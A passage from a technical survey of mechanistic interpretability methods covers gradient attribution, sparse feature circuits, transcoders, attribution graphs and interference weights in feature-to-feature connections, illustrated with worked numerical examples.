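
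An intervention gave the same result. They added the direction of each first-layer MLP feature to the residual stream, one at a time, and compared the change in the target with the gradient's prediction. The predictions were very accurate on a prompt where the target was highly active and useless on a prompt where it was off. So the gradient is reasonable for explaining why a feature is active on some text, but poor for finding what would activate it on text where it is inactive. Sufficiency tests start from such text, so the two methods apply to different cases.

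### Freezing the normalization

The last two columns of the table differ only in how the derivative treats normalization. "Frozen" means the researchers treated s, the factor by which normalization divides the stream, as a constant. They recommended freezing s where possible because the gradients then agree much better across inputs, but their comparison with ablation doesn't clearly support that recommendation. When they removed the embedding or the attention output and compared the effect with the gradient's estimate, freezing improved the estimates for two of the five features, worsened them for two, and made little difference for the fifth. For the "it is" feature, the frozen version failed completely.

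A small calculation shows how both can happen. Normalization rescales the stream to a fixed length, say 1. Suppose the rescaled stream has a component of length 0.8 along a residual feature and a perpendicular remainder of length 0.6.

| Target reads | Frozen score of the feature | Differentiated score | Drop when the feature is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature's own direction | 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.8 |
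| The remainder | 0 | −0.38 | −0.4 |

If the target reads the feature's own direction, freezing gives the right score. Differentiating gives too small a score, because it removes the part of the gradient that points along the stream. Removing the feature also shortens the stream, so normalization enlarges the remainder. If the target reads the remainder, only the differentiated score includes this effect. For a feature that makes up 0.1 of the stream, the differentiated score in the first row would be 99% of the frozen one. The choice therefore matters most in small models and early layers, where one token's embedding can make up much of the stream.

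Differentiating through the normalization also makes the scores of all parts of the stream, including the dictionary's bias and error, sum to zero, because normalization discards the stream's overall scale. Reading them as shares of the activation would therefore be misleading.

### Averaging over examples

The gradients on strongly activating examples are similar, so one can average them into a single vector for each MLP feature. Their average pairwise similarity is 0.70, which implies a similarity of about 0.84 between each gradient and the average.

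The averaged vector gives a partly global account. In a ReLU layer, averaging the Jacobian over the inputs that activate MLP feature j gives

E diag(p) W_in D

where p_k is the share of those inputs on which neuron k is on. These are the fractions that the naive product lacks, and everything else comes from the weights. The average assigns a connection to every residual feature and every token, including those that never appear in the chosen examples, which is how a search of code snippets could lead to ह.

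It stops being reliable when the fractions change. An unseen trigger may turn on different neurons, so p would no longer describe which ones are active. Averaging can also merge separate mechanisms. Suppose a feature computes ReLU(a − 0.5) + ReLU(b − 0.5), and half the activating examples have a = 1 and b = 0 while the other half have a = 0 and b = 1. The average slope is 0.5 for each input, the same as for a feature that computes half the sum of a and b. Clustering the per-example gradients would reveal the difference.

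The averages were only moderately stable. For the Python feature, the gradient at one example and the average over the 100 strongest examples shared 119 of their top 200 tokens. The quotation mark that the feature responds to ranked 159th by the single gradient and 87th by the average, behind many tokens with no apparent connection to Python. Some of these tokens did activate the feature. Others, such as "VERY", raised the activation when the researchers moved the embedding slightly towards them, but not when the researchers moved it all the way.

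The researchers had also hoped to express this feature through a few features of the first MLP. They found that 512 of the 16,384 had connections more than two standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution would put about 370 that far above its mean, so the count is less informative than it looks, but it does show that no small group stood out. Most of the 512 would be inactive on any given token, so far fewer could have large activation-times-gradient scores. The feature with the strongest connection was active on nearly the same text as the target, but it often activated strongly where the target activated weakly.

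The case studies are now mainly of historical interest. Later in 2024, their authors turned to transcoders.

### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of scoring to whole models, using dictionaries for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They rewrote each activation x as the dictionary's reconstruction plus its error ε. This leaves the model's output unchanged but makes every coefficient and every error vector a node with its own gradient. They hold ε fixed when they differentiate with respect to the features. If the software instead recomputes ε as x minus the reconstruction, raising a coefficient changes the reconstruction and ε by opposite amounts, so the gradient is always zero.

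Their main task was subject-verb agreement, with pairs of prompts that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. The metric m is the difference in log probability between the two verb forms. For each node, they estimated how much m would change if the node took its value from the other prompt, and they kept the nodes whose estimates were above a threshold. The simple gradient estimate was accurate for most nodes but too small in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they used integrated gradients with ten points along the path. Ten points give a coarse approximation. For the AND feature, with points from 0 to 0.9 of the way along the path, the neuron is on at only the last two, so each input scores 0.2 instead of 0.25.

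For an edge from node u to node d, the weight is

∂m/∂d × ∂d/∂u × (change in u)

where ∂d/∂u leaves out any route through other nodes in between. If u is a residual feature and d is a feature of the next MLP's output, the middle factor is the slope J_ji. The first factor means that an edge can be weak just because the MLP feature has little influence on the verb. To study what computes the MLP feature, one would use its activation as the metric, so that the first factor becomes 1.

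They evaluated circuits by setting every node outside the circuit C to its average over the dataset. Faithfulness is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every node at its average. If the full model scores 4, the empty circuit 0 and the chosen circuit 3, faithfulness is 0.75. For completeness, they computed the same ratio for everything except the circuit, which should be close to 0 if the circuit contains all that matters.

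About 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance in Pythia-70M, and about 500 in Gemma-2-2B. It took around 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to explain half of the performance. Removing a few of the circuit's nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task, whereas it took removing hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

The comparison favours features partly because an error node is a whole vector and can carry far more information than one neuron. Removing all the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted the model, while removing those of the attention and MLP outputs did less harm. The evaluation also left out the first third of the circuit, where features respond to specific words that differ between the training and test prompts. Circuits small enough to read are much less faithful. For agreement across a relative clause, as in "The girls that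 the teacher sees", the hand-annotated circuits had 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, and each reached a faithfulness of only 0.21.

Those circuits are still understandable. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others mark the boundaries of the relative clause, and later features promote the matching verb form. A separate test gives better evidence that the selected features matter. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could use gender in place of profession. They found its circuit in Pythia and removed the 55 of its 67 features that they judged irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy for profession rose from 62% to 88.5%, and its agreement with gender fell from 87% to 54%, close to chance. Removing 55 random features changed almost nothing.

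### What the error terms carry

Other researchers later repeated the agreement experiment on Gemma-2-2B and found that faithfulness varied widely between prompts. When the model barely prefers the correct verb, the denominator of the faithfulness ratio is close to zero, so the ratio can be very large, whether positive or negative. When they kept only prompts on which the model was confident, the average for a circuit of about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on roughly half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest. This isn't an exact replication, because they selected nodes with the simple gradient score instead of integrated gradients, but it is a good reason to look at individual prompts as well as the mean.

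They also examined what the residual stream's error nodes contribute. Setting those nodes to their averages at the last token, in all but the last two layers, reduced faithfulness to 0.13. They then restored some dictionary features to their original values. Restoring the single most important feature in layer 18 had no effect. Restoring the top 25 in that layer raised faithfulness to about 0.6, and including layer 19 raised it to between 0.8 and 0.9.

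Much of the errors' influence on this task therefore seems to pass through later features that the dictionaries capture. One possible reason is that the model builds those features gradually over several layers, and the dictionaries don't capture the unfinished versions. Another is that the errors contain ordinary features that the dictionaries never learned. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because restoring features close to the output would repair the prediction in either case.

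*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that the linearly predictable part of SAE error shrinks as dictionaries get wider, and suggests that this part consists mostly of features not yet learned, along with some dense structure that no sparse dictionary would capture. It attributes the unpredictable part mostly to the SAE itself. If that is right, a wider dictionary would turn some of the error into nameable features but leave the rest.

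Attribution graphs, which have largely replaced sparse feature circuits since 2025, are built on transcoders and still need error nodes. When tracing a single MLP feature, it is worth listing the error's score, the dot product of ε with the gradient, next to those of the residual features. If the active features score 1.2 in total and the error scores 0.8, then two fifths of the estimated contribution comes from the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't capture.

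## Replacing the MLP with a transcoder so that weights can be read

Activation-times-gradient scores hold only for the input they were computed on. One way to get connections that don't depend on the input is to train a transcoder, a substitute for the MLP whose hidden units are sparse enough to interpret, and then analyze its weights.

### How a transcoder differs from an SAE

An SAE takes in a vector and reconstructs the same vector. A transcoder takes in the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. Dunefsky and colleagues define it as

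t = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

MLP(x) ≈ W_dec t + b_dec

where x is the MLP's normalized input and t contains the features' activations. Training minimizes the squared error of the prediction plus the same kind of sparsity penalty as in an SAE, λ‖t‖₁.

Feature j has an encoder direction e_j (a row of W_enc), a threshold of −b_j, and a decoder direction d_j (a column of W_dec). It is active when e_j · x exceeds the threshold, and it then adds d_j to the output in proportion to the excess.

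A ReLU neuron works the same way, and a transcoder is itself an MLP with one hidden layer, but it is much wider and few of its units are active on any one token. For GPT-2 Small, Dunefsky and colleagues used 24,576 features to replace 3,072 neurons. In an SAE trained on the MLP's output, all the neurons' nonlinearities lie between the residual features and the encoder. A transcoder's encoder acts on the MLP's input, so the only nonlinearity between that input and a feature's activation is the feature's own threshold.

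### Splitting a connection into two factors

If we write the MLP's input as a sum of residual features plus the dictionary's error ε, the pre-activation of transcoder feature j is

b_j + c₁(e_j · f₁) + c₂(e_j · f₂) + … + e_j · ε

Each residual feature contributes its coefficient times a fixed number.

Dunefsky and colleagues derive the same result for a connection between transcoder features in two different layers. The residual stream before the later MLP includes the earlier MLP's output. Replacing that output with the transcoder's prediction, t₁d₁ + t₂d₂ + …, and taking the dot product with e_j gives the contribution of earlier feature i to the pre-activation of later feature j:

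t_i × (d_i · e_j)

This is still activation times gradient, but the gradient no longer depends on the input. The first factor gives feature i's importance on this input, and the second comes from the weights alone and gives the connection on every input.

The result depends on the earlier transcoder being accurate, since its prediction replaces the MLP's real output. Normalization also divides the contribution by a factor that varies between inputs. Dunefsky and colleagues measure this factor on each input and treat it as a constant. If the path runs through an attention head, the contribution is also multiplied by the attention weight between the two tokens, which the method takes as given.

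One can take the dot product of e_j with every token's embedding in the same way, without using any text. For one feature of GPT-2 Small's first MLP, the tokens with the highest values were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames.

Tracing an SAE feature of the MLP's output back to residual features takes two steps. The dot products of the feature's encoder row with the decoder directions d_j show which transcoder features raise or lower it. The dot products e_j · f_i then show which residual features raise or lower each of those transcoder features.

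### What remains nonlinear

Suppose a transcoder feature computes the earlier AND, ReLU(a + b − 1.5). Its weights are 1 and 1, and its threshold is 1.5.

| a | b | Contribution of a | Contribution of b | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The naive product also gave weights of 1 and 1, but it left out the threshold. Given the threshold and the fact that neither coefficient exceeds 1, we can see that the feature needs both inputs.

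The contributions add up only before the threshold is applied. In the last row, removing *a* lowers the pre-activation by 1 but the activation by only 0.5. We still need the range of each coefficient to tell an AND from an OR.

The clip feature, ReLU(a) − ReLU(a − 1), had a naive weight of 0. A transcoder can represent it with two features that each have a weight of 1 on a. One has a threshold of 0 and adds a direction u to the output, and the other has a threshold of 1 and subtracts u. Together they show that the output rises with a and then levels off.

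Because each feature has only one threshold, there are functions it can't compute. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, illustrate this with addition. Suppose a feature should be active when two digits sum to 5, so it must be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Its pre-activation is a sum of one term for each digit plus a constant, so

p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4)

If both terms on the left are positive, at least one term on the right is too, so the feature will also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The transcoder therefore needs an intermediate step. Some features found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, work like entries in a lookup table. One is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it activates features for sums ending in 5.

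### Testing transcoders on small models

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and MLP-output SAEs for GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They inserted each one into its model and measured how well the model predicted the next token over 3.2 million tokens. At similar sparsity, the transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better, and their advantage seemed to grow with model size. This is a good result because an SAE is given the MLP output it has to reconstruct, while a transcoder is given only the MLP input. However, the researchers tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used it for both, so better-tuned SAEs might have caught up.

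They also tried to interpret 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE of the MLP's input, without knowing which was which. They judged 41 of the transcoder's features interpretable and 38 of the SAE's. The difference could easily be chance, but the result is no evidence that transcoders are harder to interpret.

Their blind case studies come closer to reading a circuit from weights. They picked transcoder features at random and tried to work out what each one responds to without seeing any text that activates it. For a feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, they took one strongly activating example, with its tokens hidden, and traced the largest contributions back through the layers. The weights of the contributing features suggested a semicolon at the current token, preceded by a year, a surname and an opening parenthesis. They guessed that the feature is active on semicolons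 in citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)", and the feature's strongest activating examples confirmed the guess. The method needed activations to choose which connections to follow, so it doesn't read the circuit from weights alone, but it was still a real test because the guess could easily have been wrong.

In another test, Dunefsky and colleagues reanalyzed a circuit that other researchers had already studied in GPT-2 Small. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the model has to continue with a number above 37, and the MLP in layer 10 is important for this. They ran all 100 prompts of this form and ranked that layer's transcoder features by how much their activations varied. The most variable features were active on years in certain ranges and raised the logits of later years. The weights alone, without any prompts, were consistent with this. Two-digit numbers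 make up only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, yet they were among the tokens most strongly connected to these features through the relevant attention head.

They then set all but the k most variable features to zero, did the same with neurons, and compared how well the model still preferred later years. With fewer than 24 units, features did better than neurons. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance because it raised the logits of all two-digit numbers about equally. A few features recovered most of the original performance, but even the full transcoder didn't recover all of it.

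### Ge and colleagues' circuits

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) developed transcoders in parallel, also for GPT-2 Small, in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. They call the fixed factor "edge invariance". If the main contributor to a feature is active again on another input, the feature should be active again too, unless something new inhibits it.

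They combined transcoders for the MLPs with SAEs for the token embeddings and attention outputs. With attention patterns fixed, every direct connection in the resulting graph is linear, and the only remaining nonlinearity is the features' ReLUs. To find a circuit, they followed the gradient backwards from a target and stopped at any node whose activation times gradient fell below a threshold, so nodes that affected the target only through a discarded node received no attribution. On 20 prompts from a task of identifying the recipient in a sentence, this method recovered more of the correct answer's logit at a given circuit size than pruning after the full backward pass.

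One target was a feature in the second attention layer that is active inside square brackets. In the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", a first-MLP feature that responds to opening brackets contributed 104% of the target's activation on a 1, 103% on the 2, and 314% on the 3. These figures can exceed 100% because other contributions are negative. A feature for closing brackets inhibits the target, and one bracket has closed before the 3.

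On average, 84% of the opening-bracket contributions passed through one attention head. Connections through an attention head are fixed only for a given attention pattern, so this part of the circuit is less global than "edge invariance" suggests. Ge and colleagues also drop the SAEs' error terms from the graph because nobody can interpret them. That makes the circuits easier to read but leaves out whatever the errors contribute.

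### Cross-layer transcoders

If every MLP has its own transcoder, a feature that the model keeps strengthening appears in layer after layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. They used cross-layer transcoders to shorten such paths.

A feature of a cross-layer transcoder takes its input from the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder direction for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The predicted output of the MLP in layer ℓ is then

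ŷ_ℓ = W_{1→ℓ} a₁ + W_{2→ℓ} a₂ + … + W_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

where a₁ contains the activations of the features in layer 1, and so on. The activation function is JumpReLU, and training minimizes the prediction errors in all layers together, plus a sparsity penalty. On the Copenhagen prompt, the seven steps collapsed into features in layer 1.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The research model's largest transcoder had 10 million features, with 88 active per token on average and a normalized reconstruction error of 11.5%. Haiku's largest had 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%. Training takes a lot of compute, and they estimate that a transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would need about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

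### The replacement model and attribution graphs

Substituting the transcoder for every MLP gives a "replacement model". For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure excludes the easiest cases. Errors accumulate in this test because each layer works on inputs that earlier errors have changed.

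*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a much higher figure, 98.7%, for a replacement of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The two numbers aren't comparable because the paper used its own prompts. Any such percentage also depends on whether one adds the reconstruction errors back, since doing so would produce perfect agreement even with a poor transcoder.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model that adds back the transcoder's error, the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction, at each layer and token. The model also keeps attention patterns and normalization denominators fixed at their values from the original model's run on that prompt. Its activations and logits match the original's exactly, but only because it is built with these corrections and fixed values.

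An attribution graph displays this local model's computation. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the errors and the output logits. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A = a_s × w

where a_s is the activation of s, and w is the derivative of t's pre-activation with respect to it, with everything frozen as described. The edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation. Error nodes have edges going out but none coming in, since the transcoder can't explain where the errors come from.

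Apart from normalization, the part of w that passes directly through the residual stream is the same on every prompt, while the part that passes through attention varies. The graph is therefore local to one prompt, although it contains some global weights, many of which are interference.

One example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote each word's first letter in the right position, which in turn activate features that promote "DAG". When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for one word, the features for that word's letter became weaker, as expected from the graph.

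A full graph can have millions of edges, even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This typically reduces the number of nodes tenfold and lowers the explained share of the behaviour by 20%.

### How well the graphs predict interventions

On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graph in turn and measured the effects on later features in the original model. The rank correlation between these effects and the influences in the graph was 0.72, so a strong influence in the graph usually corresponds to a strong effect in the model.

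But direct edges between features pass this kind of test almost automatically. The intervention changes the stream along one feature's decoder direction and measures the result along another feature's encoder direction, which is nearly how the researchers computed the edge. They acknowledge this and say the real test is whether effects beyond the first edge match the graph.

Researchers also made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model, keeping attention patterns fixed in both. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Agreement got much worse over further layers, especially in the size of the changes. Researchers often had to set a feature to a negative multiple of its original value to change the model's answer, which suggests that the features capture only part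 of each mechanism.

Some graphs explain very little. For a disguised request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes. For a multiple-choice question, the graph linked the answer "B" to a feature marking the correct option but didn't show why that option was correct, because the model finds the answer through attention patterns, which the method takes as given. The attention problem doesn't arise if we ask only how one MLP builds a feature, since attention has already written its output to the residual stream, but the transcoder's error matters just as much for that question.

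### The same output by a different mechanism

A transcoder could predict the MLP's output on all the training data and still compute it differently. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a 2025 note in Anthropic's online interpretability journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, describes this as a threat to the hope for trustworthy explanations. Its toy model uses a transcoder that imitates the absolute value function on data with repeated examples.

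For an even simpler example of the problem, suppose an MLP has two neurons, one that copies a into the output direction u and one that copies b into the direction v. In the training data, a and b are either both 0 or both 1. A transcoder can then use a single feature, ReLU(a + b − 1), with decoder direction u + v. It matches the MLP exactly on all the training data, and it incurs a smaller sparsity penalty because its total activation is 1 instead of 2 when a and b are both 1. But its weights describe an AND that the MLP doesn't compute. If a is 1 and b is 0, the MLP outputs u and the transcoder outputs 0.

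According to the note, a transcoder has limited room to diverge from the model because it replaces only one step at a time. Similarly, two sorting programs that must have the same memory contents after every step are probably running the same algorithm. This is a reasonable defence of the overall sequence of steps in a circuit, but it doesn't help determine which residual features build an MLP feature, because that happens inside a single step.

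Comparing derivatives can detect the divergence. When a and b are both 1, a small increase in a changes the MLP's output only along u, but changes the transcoder's output along both u and v. As two-by-two matrices, the MLP's Jacobian is the identity and the transcoder's is all ones. Treated as lists of four numbers, they have a cosine similarity of 0.71, although the two outputs are identical at that point.

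Cross-layer transcoders can also diverge from the model's computation because a feature may skip steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that in a toy model of Boolean functions, where the true circuit is known, cross-layer transcoders can rewrite a computation of several steps as a sum of one-step computations. Suppose layer 1 computes a AND b, and layer 2 uses the result to compute another output. A feature in layer 1 can write both outputs directly, which takes one active feature instead of two but hides the second step. Ameisen and colleagues saw a possible example on the Copenhagen prompt, where separate transcoders for each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, but the cross-layer graph didn't. A single-layer transcoder is therefore the safer choice for finding out what a particular MLP does.

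### Transcoder features that are really neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined how transcoder features relate to MLP neurons, using 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They first had to define an input direction for a gated neuron, because all of these models have gated MLPs.

When the gate value g = w_gate · x is large and positive, the neuron's output is close to g × u, where u = w_in · x. This product can be written as

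g × u = ((u + g)² − (u − g)²) / 4

A neuron's output is strongly positive when x has a large component along w_in + w_gate, and strongly negative when x has a large component along w_gate − w_in. Each neuron is therefore treated as two units, one for positive outputs and one for negative outputs. A transcoder feature counts as a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

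In the late layers of the smallest of the Gemma models, neuron features made up 6% of the dictionaries but 58% of all feature activations. In the largest, they made up 37% of the dictionaries and 83% of activations. Early layers had far fewer neuron features. These features were also important in circuits for known tasks. Removing the contributions of the neuron features for addition in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

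The other features are a bigger concern for anyone reading weights. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the real MLP's. The neuron features alone reached about the same value, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. Part of the low total is unavoidable because the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian can't exceed the number of active features, so it can't match the dense Jacobian of the full MLP. But keeping only the MLP's most active neurons also limits the rank, and in late layers the resulting Jacobian matched the full MLP's at least as well as the transcoder's did.

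Retraining with a different random seed gave a similar result. In a dictionary of about 256,000 features, roughly 20,400 had a close match in the second run, and 12,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, the number of matches rose only to 22,000. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that neurons may be the only consistent MLP structure that transcoders learn. But about half of the features that recurred in the largest dictionary weren't neuron features, so transcoders may learn other consistent structure too.

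In another experiment, a transcoder's encoder directions started at the neurons' directions, with a little noise added. After training, 92% of its features had an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% after a random start, and the two transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output about equally well. Because two very different dictionaries can be similarly accurate, a transcoder's accuracy is weak evidence that its weights show the MLP's own connections.

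The remaining features can still be meaningful. For 76% of 1,500 common two-word phrases, the transcoder feature that best detected the phrase had its strongest example on that phrase. For neurons, the figure was close to zero. Transcoder features can thus be more specific than any neuron. Some combine two to four neurons into a cleaner unit, such as a feature for red that combined neurons that each also respond to other things. However, the features may describe the text accurately without corresponding to a unit that the MLP computes.

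Shabalin and Piotrowski also built replacement models that keep only the most active neurons and pass their output through a trained linear map. They changed the model's predictions less than transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Some of the difference in predictions may be because the linear map was trained partly to minimize that same measure of change, while transcoders are normally trained only to reconstruct the MLP's output.

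Most of these tests used single-layer transcoders in dense models. In two cross-layer transcoders, features that wrote more to later layers tended to be less similar to any neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. This fits the worry about skipped steps, but the researchers call it preliminary. It helps to compare a transcoder feature with its closest neuron before interpreting the feature's weights. If the two match, researchers can test a prediction from the weights on the real neuron.

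### Mixtures of linear transforms

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, argue that transcoders break a computation into too many small pieces, such as the lookup table for addition. Their alternative replaces the MLP with a sum of linear transforms, only a few of which are active on any input:

MLP(x) ≈ φ(g₁ · x − b₁) U₁V₁x + φ(g₂ · x − b₂) U₂V₂x + …

Here g_r and b_r determine when transform r is active and how strongly. A transcoder feature always writes in one direction, but a transform can send different residual features in different directions. The contribution of residual feature i to an SAE feature of the MLP's output with encoder row e_j is

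(activation of transform r) × c_i × (e_j · U_r V_r f_i)

Each transform has its own fixed table of connections, and the input determines which tables apply. This is closer to how a ReLU MLP works, since its Jacobian also stays constant as the input changes, until a neuron switches on or off.

The matrices U_r and V_r have limited rank, which keeps the number of parameters manageable. The best mixture found for the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku had ranks from 32 to 512, with twice as many transforms at each rank as at the next higher one. At a given number of active units, even the smallest mixtures reconstructed the MLP's output better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. In the 18-layer model, the mixtures' Jacobians were also much closer to the MLP's. The transcoders' Jacobians seemed to get less faithful as the transcoders grew, while the mixtures' Jacobians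 were more stable.

However, comparing mixtures and transcoders at equal numbers of active units favours the mixtures. One active transform of rank 512 can carry 512 independent directions, while an active transcoder feature carries one. Understanding the transform requires explaining all of its directions.

Lindsey and colleagues could usually tell when a transform was active, for example on full stops or Spanish text, but found it harder to tell what it did. They trained SAEs before and after the layer and used the weights alone to find the strongest connections between the two sets of features through each transform. These connections were hard to interpret, probably because many of the large values were interference. Attribution graphs, which include only what is active on one prompt, worked better. Even in these graphs, some transforms seemed redundant, such as a "France" transform that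 connected a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature. Lindsey and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

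## Telling working connections from interference in feature-to-feature weights

With a transcoder in place of the MLP, residual feature i connects to transcoder feature j through the fixed weight e_j · f_i. Many of the largest weights come from residual features that don't help build feature j, because features in superposition have overlapping directions, and the dot product includes this overlap whether or not the model uses it.

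### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network should copy three features through a two-dimensional hidden layer. It computes h = Wx and then ReLU(Wᵀh), where the columns of W are three unit vectors 120 degrees apart. The virtual weights between inputs and outputs are the entries of WᵀW. Each feature has a weight of 1 to itself and cos 120° = −0.5 to each of the others.

The intended circuit has no cross-connections, but anyone reading these weights would conclude that each feature inhibits the other two.

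| Inputs | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Intended output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 | 1, 0.4, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes the false readings and the output is correct. When two are active, each lowers the other's reading, and a weak one can disappear. As in the pentagon example, this causes little error on average if the features rarely occur together. Training couldn't remove the errors while keeping all three features, because three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles.

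For n unit vectors in d dimensions, the squared dot products of one vector with all the others sum to at least n/d − 1 on average. Three vectors spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane meet this bound exactly, since each has two squared dot products of 0.25, which sum to 0.5. For 16,384 features in a 512-dimensional stream, the bound is 31, while a feature's squared weight to itself is 1. A typical overlap at this bound would be about 0.04, but if the overlaps were normally distributed, the largest of a feature's 16,383 overlaps would be about 0.17. A working connection with a weight of 0.1 would rank below that overlap.

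The weights between features are therefore in superposition too, which Olah and colleagues call weight superposition. An interference weight is a virtual weight that exists because of this superposition and is irrelevant or harmful to what the model does.

### A toy model with a known circuit

To study interference where the right answer is known, Olah and colleagues reused the 2022 toy model of superposition, treating it as a very simple circuit that copies each input. In one version, 100 features share 20 dimensions and each is active 2% of the time. They trained this version twice with different random seeds and compared the virtual weights. The real weights were clearly positive in both runs, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other.

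In that model, one could remove most of the interference by discarding small weights. A second model shows why this can fail. Its target is

y = ReLU(Ax + v)

where A is a matrix of intended connections among 128 features and every entry of v is −0.1. The features form eight blocks of 16. Within a block, each connection exists with probability 0.1 and has a random strength between 0 and 1, so about 205 of the 16,384 entries of A are nonzero. The trained network has to pass everything through 16 dimensions:

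ŷ = ReLU(W_up W_down x + b)

Ideally, the product W_up W_down, which contains the virtual weights, would equal A. In the toy model, however, the real and interfering weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. Olah and colleagues had seen a similar overlap in the one-layer language model of *Towards Monosemanticity*, for a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. They had to choose the toy model's settings carefully to reproduce the overlap, and the behaviour they wanted didn't last when they trained the model to convergence.

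One definition of interference is the difference between the observed weights and ideal ones. The weights treated as ideal come from training a larger model in which every pair of features has its own free weight. Under another definition, a virtual weight is interference if removing it alone lowers the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, or leaves it unchanged.

Both definitions classify the −0.5 weights in the three-feature example as interference. They differ when the bottleneck shrinks a useful weight. If the ideal weight is 1 and the model has 0.6, the connection contains −0.4 of interference under the first definition but is entirely real under the second. A practical problem with the first definition is that the larger model may learn connections that the original lacked the capacity to represent. The second requires a separate loss measurement for every pair of features.

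In another version, the features formed two sets of 100 that were never active at the same time. Weights between the sets varied more than weights within a set, and some were large and negative. This makes sense because an overlap does no harm if the two features are never active together. The largest weights in a table may therefore connect features that never occur together in text.

Features can share a weight, so an observed weight is not always a real part plus noise. Suppose a network stores two features in one dimension as h = x₁ − x₂ and has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles either feature, and ReLU(2h) and ReLU(−2h) then recover the doubled values when only one feature is active. If the weights for the two tasks added, the shared weight would be 4. Methods that recover a sparse signal from a compressed sum may therefore not work here.

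Olah and colleagues present all this as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in it. They are also unsure whether to ignore interference weights, which do affect the network's calculations. One hypothesis is that these weights help cause adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. The Hindi character that activated a feature for `('` in an earlier case study might be an example, since it's hard to see why training would have favoured the connection. One should keep such weights when looking for what could trigger an MLP feature, but would want to remove them when looking for the circuit the model learned.

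### Using data on which features are active together

Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem in their 18-layer model. They listed the largest virtual weights of a cross-layer transcoder feature that promotes names of games. Many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

Their remedy is to multiply each weight by a statistic of how the two features behave on text. With V_ij for the virtual weight from source i to target j, the expected residual attribution (ERA) is

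ERA_ij = E[a_i · 1(a_j > 0)] × V_ij

where a_i and a_j are the features' activations, E is the average over a dataset, and 1(a_j > 0) is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. This is the average contribution that the source makes to the target through the residual stream, counting only tokens where the target is active. Dunefsky and colleagues had used the same quantity.

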